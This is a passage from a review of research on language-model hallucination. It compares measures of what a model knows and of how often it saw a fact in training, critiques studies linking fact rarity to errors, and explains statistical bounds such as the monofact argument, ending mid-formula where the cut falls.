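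How much a model appears to know also depends on the type of question. *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) tested for the same kind of background knowledge in two ways. Direct questions identified 110 items that the model knew, while asking it only to judge statements identified 436. Judging a statement is easier than answering a question, but a guess is also more likely to be right, so the larger figure may include many lucky guesses. There is no standard test. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) considers true-or-false questions, the model's internal states and fact-checked biographies as alternative ways to decide whether a model knows a fact.

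### One question, three models

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Three models each answer the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" ten times. To keep the arithmetic simple, each answer's probability equals the fraction of samples with that answer, the greedy answer is the most common one, and all of SliCK's prompts produce the same pattern.

| | Ten sampled answers | Surprisal of "Warsaw" (bits) | Ordinary entropy (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) | SliCK grade |
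|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Paris 9, Warsaw 1 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Weakly known |
| Model B | Warsaw 4, Warszawa 3, "Warsaw, Poland" 3 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 0 | Highly known |
| Model C | Warsaw 4, Paris 3, Kraków 2, Lyon 1 | 1.32 | 1.85 | 1.85 | Highly known |

Model A looks the best informed by ordinary entropy, although nine of its ten answers are wrong. Semantic entropy correctly moves B to the top but still puts A ahead of C. Surprisal and the SliCK grade show that A knows least, but neither distinguishes B, which is always right, from C, which is wrong six times out of ten. Adding the probabilities of every form of the right answer would give 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C. These sums rank the models sensibly, but computing them requires a list of all the forms the answer could take.

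### Reading the model's internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small program, often a weighted sum, that predicts something from these numbers. To build one that detects correct answers, researchers record the hidden states for answers they know to be right or wrong, then find the weights that best separate the two groups.

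*Inside-Out* compares a probe with measures that use only the model's output. For each question, it pairs every right candidate answer with every wrong one and computes K, the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The Volvo question had two right candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, the geometric mean two, P(True) five and the probe all eight. But the probe's highest score was 0.465, so using a cutoff of 0.5 to judge each answer separately would have rejected all six candidates, including the two right ones.

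On about 1,700 questions, the probe's average K was 40% higher than the best output measure's, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples. The researchers call this hidden knowledge. The results are good evidence that a model can hold information that its answers don't show, but the size of the gap depends on the probe and the output measures it is compared with.

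Probes need training data and may pick up information that the model itself doesn't use, as Katz notes in a summary of earlier work. A probe that predicts an answer is wrong may also have detected only that the model is unsure, which doesn't show that the model contains the right answer. *Inside-Out* reduces this risk by ranking all the candidate answers to the same question.

The result from Ye and colleagues is more vulnerable to this problem. The smallest OLMo 2 model correctly answered 54% of questions about entities that appear exactly once in the training data and 87% of questions about frequent ones. A linear probe scored 84% for the rare entities and 82% for the frequent ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the rare facts but fails to express them. However, the probe had to separate right answers from wrong ones, which it could do by detecting uncertainty. A second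 probe on the same model scored 76% for rare entities and 91% for frequent ones, so the choice of probe could have changed the conclusion.

Some probes estimate what a model knows before it has written anything. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the sentence "This document describes ..." with the name of an entity at the end. Their probe, KEEN, averages the hidden states for the name from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model, and uses the result to predict what fraction of questions about the entity the model will answer correctly. For entities outside the probe's training set, the correlation between the predicted and actual fractions was 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. KEEN gives one number per entity, so it can't distinguish how well a model knows Obama's birthplace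 from how well it knows the names of his primary-school teachers.

An estimate like this might only reflect which questions are hard for every model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data, each trained to predict whether it could answer a question. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own results than each other's, which suggests that the predictions partly reflect what each model knows.

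A probe may also fail on material unlike its training examples. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.69, well below semantic entropy, and it did worse on question sets it had not trained on. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) examines the same problem in medical questions. It compares a probe with P(True), the average entropy of the tokens in an answer, and self-consistency, which is the fraction of three sampled answers that agree with the greedy answer. Self-consistency takes little compute, but with three samples it has only four possible values.

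### Counting what the model read

All of these measures are taken from the model, but measuring exposure requires the training text. Most developers keep that text private, so many researchers, including Cheang and colleagues, use Wikipedia page views instead. Page views are free and work for any model, but they measure public interest rather than exposure. Someone who became famous after a model's training ended may have millions of views and barely appear in its training text.

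Gottesman and Geva found that an entity's page views only weakly predicted accuracy on questions about it, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.32. This may be partly because a few pages have extremely high view counts, which distort an ordinary correlation. When they used the logarithm of the views and set a threshold, the correlation with the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B rose from 0.37 to 0.65, just below KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still did better in all their tests, but using raw page views can make popularity look less important than it is.

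With open training data, researchers can count the documents that mention an entity. It is better to count those that mention the subject and the answer together, as Du and colleagues did for Pythia. Ye and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for exact matches with entity names, which they acknowledge can miss paraphrases and indirect mentions. A search for "William Shakespeare" would miss documents that only call him the Swan of Avon, and a search for a common name would mix up different people. Like KEEN's score, a count for an entity is weak evidence of how well a model knows any particular fact.

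Even a perfect count can't show whether the model stored the fact. Internal probes and the test that Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts come closer to measuring storage, but both need access or materials that many studies lack. Sampling the model's answers is easier, but researchers who classify a fact as unknown because the model answers wrongly can't then use missing knowledge as an independent explanation of those wrong answers.

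| Measure | What it mainly captures | Does it need the right answer? | Does it work on closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in a fill-in-the-blank test | Retrievability from one prompt | Yes | Only if the service reveals enough token probabilities |
| Probability or surprisal of the right answer | Retrievability from one prompt | Yes | Only if the service reveals that probability |
| KaRR | Retrievability across phrasings | Yes, with its alternative names | Rarely, because it needs many token probabilities |
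| P(True) | Confidence in a proposed answer; some evidence of storage if that answer is right | Only to test recognition of the right answer | Approximately, by asking many times |
| Ordinary entropy | Confidence, mixed with variety of wording | No | Approximately, by counting identical answers |
| Semantic entropy | Confidence | No | Yes, in the discrete version |
| SliCK grades | Retrievability across prompts | Yes | Yes, if the service allows greedy decoding and sampling |
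| Probe that ranks answers | Storage, if the probe isn't using other cues | Yes, for training and testing | No |
| KEEN | Expected retrievability of facts about an entity | Only for training | No |
| Page views | Exposure, roughly | No | Yes |
| Counts in the training text | Exposure | Only to count the subject and answer together | No, unless the training text is public |

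## The view that models fabricate about what they have rarely read

Rarity in the training text is the easiest of the three senses of "little information" to study, and most studies of it find more errors about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It is less clear how much of the error is due to rarity, partly because many studies measure exposure only roughly.

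### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A program linked each name in the text to an entry in a public database, so that different names for the same person counted as one. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

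They then tested two families of open models with public training data, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on two standard collections of questions. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (another word for weights), answered 25% of the questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. However, when the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of 10 may mean that only three or four documents state the fact.

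It was important to count documents that contained both the subject and the answer. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, neither the number of documents mentioning the subject alone nor the number mentioning the answer alone predicted accuracy. Famous subjects seem to help mainly because they appear more often with the answers to questions about them.

Models do worse on questions about rare facts, but probably not because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did GPT-Neo when it was given a paragraph containing the answer. *CommonWhy* (2026) controls for difficulty in questions that require some reasoning. It uses the same common-sense rules to build questions about well-known and obscure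 entities, so the reasoning stays the same, and all the models still did worse on the obscure ones.

The best evidence that exposure is a cause comes from an experiment by Kandpal and colleagues. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. Then they picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. There was little difference on questions with few documents, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

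The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but this doesn't separate the effect of losing those documents from the effect of less training. They needed to show that accuracy held up on questions whose documents were still there. Still, a slight overall decline is unlikely to explain a large drop that grew with the number of deleted documents. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) supports the causal claim on a smaller scale. It trained existing models further and varied how often two people appeared alongside certain institutions, and the models' preferences moved towards the more frequent pairing in all nine runs.

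Exposure doesn't explain all of BLOOM's errors, because it got over 40% of the questions wrong even when there were about 10,000 relevant documents. This matters for the share reading of the conjecture, because TriviaQA's questions are often about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Many of BLOOM's errors on it were therefore probably about facts that were not especially rare.

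### Page views and newer models

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. They used Wikidata triples to build PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, and deliberately included many obscure subjects. They tested ten models, and the best, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. Within most relations, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the subject's page views. The correlation was about 0.1 for the weakest model and 0.4 for the strongest.

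A correlation of 0.4 is moderate, but it relates page views to single right-or-wrong answers, which chance affects a great deal. On questions about which country something is in, however, accuracy was high and did not depend on page views. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the models were often guessing from the name, as one could guess Jean Marais's native language. A correct answer about a rare subject is therefore weak evidence that the model had read about it.

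The two studies disagree about whether larger models do better on rare facts. On the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for GPT-3. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scale mostly helps with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily but slowly with model size. If the trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as its largest version has, to match people who had the relevant text. Extrapolating so far from one family of models is very risky because it assumes that only size changes.

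Newer models still do worse on rare subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) asked models to write longer texts about rivers, natural disasters and cars, and scored the accuracy of their claims. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. A Llama model's score fell from 0.39 on popular rivers to 0.15 on rare ones, and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, but hardly changed on cars (0.33 and 0.35). As with PopQA's countries, the effect depends on the kind of fact.

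Models' lower-ranked predictions also suggest that they lack information about rare subjects. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined where the right answer ranked among possible next tokens when two small models were confidently wrong. On PopQA, its median rank was 16 for one model and 42 for the other, but on TriviaQA the right answer usually ranked near the top.

### A formula for model size and exposure

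In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) put model size and exposure into one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from "Energy" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". They measured exposure by the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly literature. It lists about 8.6 million works on energy and 32 on preventing rural school dropout.

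The models produced 8,913 references. The service SourceVerify searched for each one in several catalogues and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records. Matching fields raised the reference's authenticity score, and contradictory ones lowered it. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying authenticity by relevance gave a quality score from 0 to 1. Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so his co-authors checked its accuracy without him. Its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time, and it never accepted a reference that they considered fabricated.

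The researchers fitted their formula to 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

S is the number of works on the topic and P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the formula to match the reported scores. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), called a sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It rises most steeply where its value is near 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on rural school dropout.

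The slopes show how much ten times the parameters or ten times the literature would add:

| Starting quality | With ten times the parameters | With ten times the literature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

A topic would need about 1,650 times as much literature to match the effect of giving a model ten times as many parameters. Exposure can still matter, because topics differ in exposure far more than models differ in size. The literature on energy is about 270,000 times as large as the literature on rural school dropout, while the largest of the 16 models has 405 times as many parameters as the smallest. Some of the apparent effect of size may also come from other improvements, because larger models often have better training data.

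Size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and adding exposure raises this to 60%. Smith and colleagues also report figures of 74% to 94% within individual families of models, but those fits relate each model's average quality to its size alone, using only three to six models per family, so they provide no evidence about exposure. Fitting the published averages for the six Llama models in this way gives the same 94%.

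The results for each model provide better evidence for exposure. For 37 of the 38 models, quality was higher on topics with more literature, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. Model size also leaves a lot unexplained. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 for quality, while Qwen3 8B, with the same number of parameters, averaged only 0.05.

### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula using superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has independent directions for. We can picture each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and recalling one fact brings in a little interference from others. Two nearly random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million.

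On this account, reading about a fact more often strengthens its signal, while adding parameters gives the model more dimensions and lowers the noise. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is the sum of an exposure term and a size term, as in the formula. The sigmoid keeps the result between 0 and 1.

This would explain why the models fail in different ways. When noise swamps nearly everything, a model can only produce text that looks like a reference. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used an author named Smith in all 24 topics. Mid-sized models often name a real paper but get some details wrong. The largest models usually get every detail right on well-covered topics.

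The account is plausible but largely untested. Smith and colleagues did not measure signals or interference inside any of the models, and they acknowledge that their data fit the sigmoid but do not rule out other forms. They chose the sigmoid partly for convenience, because it keeps quality between 0 and 1.

### What the number of works measures

A more serious problem is that S is a property of the topic, not of any one paper. When a literature is large, models may have read about the same papers many times, but there are also more papers to choose from. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't separate repetition from breadth.

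A topic's breadth alone could produce a large effect. Suppose a model remembers 1% of the papers on every topic. It would remember about 12,000 papers on climate change and could easily list ten, but it would probably remember none of the 32 on rural school dropout. Its scores on the two topics would be very different, even though it was equally likely to remember any given paper.

The prompt made the problem worse by requiring ten references and forbidding commentary. A model that could produce only three real, relevant references had to fabricate seven more, repeat some or break the instructions. Models rarely returned fewer than ten, and they produced 98% of the references requested. The results therefore apply to prompts that do not allow a model to give fewer references, and error rates could be much lower with prompts that do.

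Citation counts give some evidence about individual papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B referenced correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median fell as model size increased. We would expect this if models learn the most discussed papers first and larger models also learn less discussed ones. If a model remembered papers at random, the ones it got right would not tend to be highly cited, so breadth can't be the whole explanation.

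The researchers also use the formula to estimate how large a model must be to fix the errors on obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had a quality of 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. They say that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic, but the printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. Either size is far larger than the models in the study. Both estimates also depend on the assumption that a larger model could list ten good references on a topic with only 32 works.

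### Counting individual facts across languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, avoid the problem with topics by counting exposure for each fact. They asked OLMo-7B about each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that mention the subject and the answer together. Asking about the same facts in every language makes the comparison much fairer, because some languages have far less training text than others.

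The correlation between the logarithm of the document count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. This very strong correlation describes the overall trend, but counts are much less reliable for predicting single answers. For each language, the researchers looked for the document count that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and these cutoffs classified between 60% and 84% of the answers correctly. The English cutoff classified 82% correctly, but the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked almost as well. Most of the facts are common in English, so differences in exposure can have little effect there.

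The model correctly answered some questions about facts that were rare in the question's language. In Arabic, for example, it correctly answered 209 questions about facts that fell below the best cutoff of 3,485 documents. Liu and colleagues argue that the model had learned many such facts from English text. As evidence, they found that its internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for the rare facts it got right than for those it got wrong. Guessing may also have helped, because many of the correct answers involved relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a place is in. If knowledge carries over between languages, counting documents in only one language underestimates a model's exposure to a fact.

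Other comparisons across languages are harder to interpret. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates for 11 small open models in 30 languages and found no correlation between a language's rate and how much web text or how many Wikipedia articles it has. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.8% of tokens), and Hebrew had the highest (16.8%).

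This is weaker evidence against the exposure view than it looks, because the questions came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the models answered different questions in Sindhi and Hebrew. The detector that found the hallucinations was also trained on machine-translated examples, and people checked its performance in only five languages, which included neither Sindhi nor Hebrew. A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, suggests this as the reason for low rates in Swahili and Yoruba.

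Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the opposite pattern. Depending on the model, between 18% and 60% of answers in Icelandic contained a hallucination, compared with 1% to 7% in English. This seems to support the exposure view, but not knowing the facts can't explain the difference, because the models were given a passage containing the answer and the test counted claims that the passage did not support. The models may have understood Icelandic less well, or the detector may have raised more false alarms in it.

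### Knowing the subject but not its details

A model may also have read a lot about a subject but little about some of the facts about it. *KGHaluBench* tries to separate not knowing a subject from not knowing particular facts about it. It picks entities at random from Wikidata and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the overview with a description of the entity. If they are too different, it counts the response as an entity-level hallucination, meaning that the model doesn't seem to know who or what the subject is. Otherwise, it checks the three details.

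When models did not abstain, the average rate of entity-level hallucination was 55% for those with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 12% for the larger proprietary models. The share of wrong details differed less between the two groups, at about 52% and 27%. According to the benchmark paper, larger models usually recognise the subject but still lack specific knowledge about it. This fits the earlier example of Obama's primary-school teachers.

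The two rates aren't directly comparable, though. The program checks details only when a model passes the first test, and larger models pass it for more entities, probably including more obscure ones, so their questions at the second stage are harder. This would make their progress on details look smaller than it is. The program also counts a missing detail as wrong, although leaving something out is not a hallucination. The comparison is between models of different sizes, so it doesn't show how either rate changes with exposure.

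Error rates are an imperfect measure of ignorance because they also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Two of the small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave an overview that matched the entity for 38.8% of questions, so they seem to recognise about the same number of subjects. But Llama produced entity-level hallucinations on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined 31% of the time and Gemma only 3%. Differences in exposure are unlikely to explain this gap.

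### Invented medical codes

The clearest contrary result comes from Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign codes to phrases in 68 hospital discharge summaries. The codes came from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary in which each concept has its own number. When the researchers marked the phrases and asked only for the codes, 14% to 19% of the codes the models gave did not exist in the current US edition.

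If rarity causes hallucination, models should invent codes more often for rare medical concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.039, which is statistically significant because the sample is large but corresponds to only about 0.15% of the variance. The frequency of the phrase itself made no significant difference. Some of the worst results were for abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and MCHC.

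The best reply is that Born and colleagues measured the wrong kind of exposure. They counted how often concepts appear in 100,000 discharge summaries, not how often the models' training text pairs each concept with its SNOMED code. A model needs to have been trained on the two together to answer correctly, and a doctor may write "MCV" in thousands of notes without ever writing its code. Kandpal and colleagues found the same problem with trivia questions. When the subject and answer rarely appeared together, the frequency of the subject alone did not predict accuracy.

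A second reply is that the codes are arbitrary strings. A model that half remembers where someone was born may still name the right city, but one wrong digit makes a code wrong. The last digit of every SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the others, so a small mistake usually produces a code that can't exist. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had an incorrect check digit. This reply explains why invented codes are common, but not why frequency makes so little difference. Exposure should matter most for arbitrary facts, since a model can't work them out from anything else. The second reply therefore works only with the first, that the study did not count exposure to the codes.

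Born and colleagues also count a code as hallucinated only if it doesn't exist. A real code for the wrong concept is a false answer too, and these made up between 68% and 80% of wrong answers across the three models. Opus, for example, gave the correct code 45% of the time, a non-existent one 14% of the time, and a real code that did not match the reference the other 41%. If models tend to give a related real code when they don't know a rare concept, those errors would be missing from the correlation. Some of the codes counted as hallucinated were also real, because GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a valid code from a different medical vocabulary.

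Born and colleagues report an ordinary correlation and do not mention taking logarithms. Because a few concepts are far more frequent than the rest, this may make the relationship look weaker than it is, as with Gottesman and Geva's page views. Another result fits the exposure view slightly better. The models invented codes somewhat more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. The researchers attribute this to general concepts being better represented in training data, but they did not check.

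They also work for a company that sells a competing system, which supplied the frequency counts and many of the reference codes. This gives them a reason to emphasise the models' failures, although it is hard to see how it would have weakened the correlation. A proper test would count how often each concept appears with its code in the training text, which is not public for any of the three models. The result is good evidence that models don't hallucinate less when the subject is common, but only weak evidence against the view that they hallucinate less when they have had more exposure to the fact itself.

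## The view that limited data and memory make such errors unavoidable

Experiments like Kandpal and colleagues' show that models make more errors about rare facts, but they can't show whether a better model would avoid those errors. Three mathematical results address this question by proving that even an idealised learner, with clean data and perfect training, must make some errors. The cause is missing data in one result, a memory too small to hold every answer in another, and a memory too small to recognise which statements are true in the third.

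### The Good-Turing estimate

The first result relies on a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of fact, many of them repeats, and 200 facts, called monofacts, appear exactly once. The method uses the number of monofacts to estimate how likely the next statement from the same source is to be a fact that the collection doesn't contain.

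Pick any of the 1,000 statements and imagine that it arrived last. It was new at that point only if no other statement in the collection gives the same fact, which means it must be a monofact. That is true of 200 statements out of 1,000, so the last one had a 20% chance of being new, and the next should have about the same chance. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass:

missing mass ≈ facts seen exactly once / observations = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

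A fact with probability *p* has a chance of *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) of appearing exactly once in *n* observations. Summing this over all facts and dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 observations. The estimate works however unevenly the source repeats its facts. It requires independent draws from a source that doesn't change, and web text only roughly meets that condition.

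### Why a calibrated model fills the gap with falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala apply this estimate to language models. They consider "arbitrary" facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday and where, which nobody could work out from other facts. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact, that every document is true, that the model writes without a prompt, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Their most important assumption is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

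The model must also be calibrated, in a sense adapted to writing. The statements that it produces with probability *z* each must have an average probability of *z* in the source of the training text.

In the example, unseen facts make up about 20% of what the source will produce next, so a calibrated model must give unseen statements at least about 20% of its own probability. It has no way to tell which of them are true. If there are 1,000 false ones for every true one, only about 0.02% of what the model writes will be unseen truths, and about 19.98% will be false. The full bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

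hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here *s* measures how heavily falsehoods outnumber facts, and the last term allows for sampling error. For 99% certainty, that term is about 0.20 with 1,000 documents, which cancels the whole 20%. With a million documents it is 0.006, so the guarantee is useful only for large collections.

Kalai and Vempala also show that these assumptions don't imply a much higher minimum hallucination rate. A program that repeats a random training fact 80% of the time and makes up a statement the other 20% is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

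Monofacts matter to the bound because their number shows how many other facts are missing from the training text. The bound therefore connects hallucination to facts the model has no information about, and doesn't directly cover facts it has a little information about. Nor does it imply that models get the monofacts themselves wrong, and a model could reproduce all 200 of them correctly.

The bound also varies by kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunch should be false. But even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs and in several indexes, so few references should appear only once, and the bound for them is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have another cause, possibly limited model capacity. If they are right, missing data is not the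 main reason for the fabricated references that Smith and colleagues collected.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

People usually ask models questions, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to both. In their version, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible ones, and each training example either gives that answer or says "I don't know". Instead of monofacts, they count the questions that appear exactly once with an answer, as a share of all training examples. If that share is 20% for birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates, then with 99% probability:

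error rate ≥ 20% − 2/364 − miscalibration − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

The first two terms give 19.5%. The last term depends on the number of training examples, *N*. It is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion.

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares writing an answer with judging one. It uses a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. Any language model can take this test by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. The proof shows that the rate at which a model writes errors is at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus small corrections. No method can pick out the right birthday of someone missing from the training data, so a calibrated model will sometimes write a wrong one. The same argument covers errors with other causes, such as when a model miscounts the letters in a word because it is badly suited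 to the task.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose a model's more probable statements have a higher total probability under the model than in the training text. Scaling down their probabilities would then reduce the training loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss can't have this mismatch. Later training can bring the mismatch back. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

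The result therefore applies to models straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the broader claim that hallucination is inevitable, and describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It avoids errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after later training largely because benchmarks reward guessing.

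### Changing the monofact rate on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the monofact rate affects hallucination by building training sets with chosen monofact rates. In their simplest experiment, each fact was a list of six items about a film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 lists and had each model generate 10,000 more. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

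A hallucination rate of 50% at a monofact rate of 100% doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But the trend is weaker support for the bound than it appears. A bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can combine two films because it doesn't use the title. Raising the monofact rate in a sample of fixed size also adds more different films that the model can combine. These two effects might produce much of the trend on their own. Models that used more of the preceding text did hallucinate less, although Miao and Kearns report that hallucination's relationship with the monofact rate and miscalibration stayed the same.

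They also made the models less calibrated, while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by counting some training examples more than once. In bigram models, counting 312 of 5,000 examples an extra time halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They then fine-tuned T5-Small, a small version of Google's T5, on 10,000 invented biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training raised miscalibration and cut hallucination by about 40%. This is consistent with the bound, which allows less hallucination when miscalibration is higher.

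The effect depended on the model, however. On GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition early in training reduced it by only 8% to 10%. The reduction may also be of little use to someone who asks about a particular person. A model that writes more often about the people it has memorised will make fewer errors when the prompt doesn't specify a person, but it won't be more accurate about anyone else. When Miao and Kearns gave T5-Small a name and had it complete a fact about that person, its accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition, whereas without the repetition it kept improving slowly.

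### Objections to the monofact bound

The bound subtracts miscalibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same basic assumptions about facts, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone can't prevent this because nearly every unseen statement is false, so only a model that repeats its training data is safe.

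This makes the result more general, but it also shows how much the result depends on the definition of a fact. Das and Srivastava point out that, in this framework, a statement counts as true only if the source of the training text could produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that doesn't occur in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If they were, a model could almost never make a correct prediction about something new. The paper instead assumes that some unseen statements form a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on the frontier should make one discovery for every hallucination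 there.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to predict chemical formulas and edits to DNA sequences. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the models correctly predicted more unseen formulas and edits. In a further test of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database as the training data, hallucinations also increased with the monofact rate. For materials, however, they counted combinations of elements that appeared once, such as iron and oxygen, so these monofacts were not single facts. To check whether the gain in correct predictions came simply from more varied data, they fixed the number of different combinations, and the gain remained.

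The best reply is that the bound applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. But many ordinary facts fall between these two kinds. A birthday is close to arbitrary, but Jean Marais's native language is not. For facts like his native language, the monofact rate may overstate how often a model has to be wrong.

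### Facts the model read but could not keep

Missing data can't explain errors about facts that the training text does contain. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study these errors by limiting the model's memory. They imagine *N* questions, each with one of *K* possible answers, assigned at random so that no answer gives a clue to another. The model sees the answers to *M* of the questions, stores what it can in *B* bits and then has to answer a question picked at random from all *N*. Its expected error rate is at least:

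(M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

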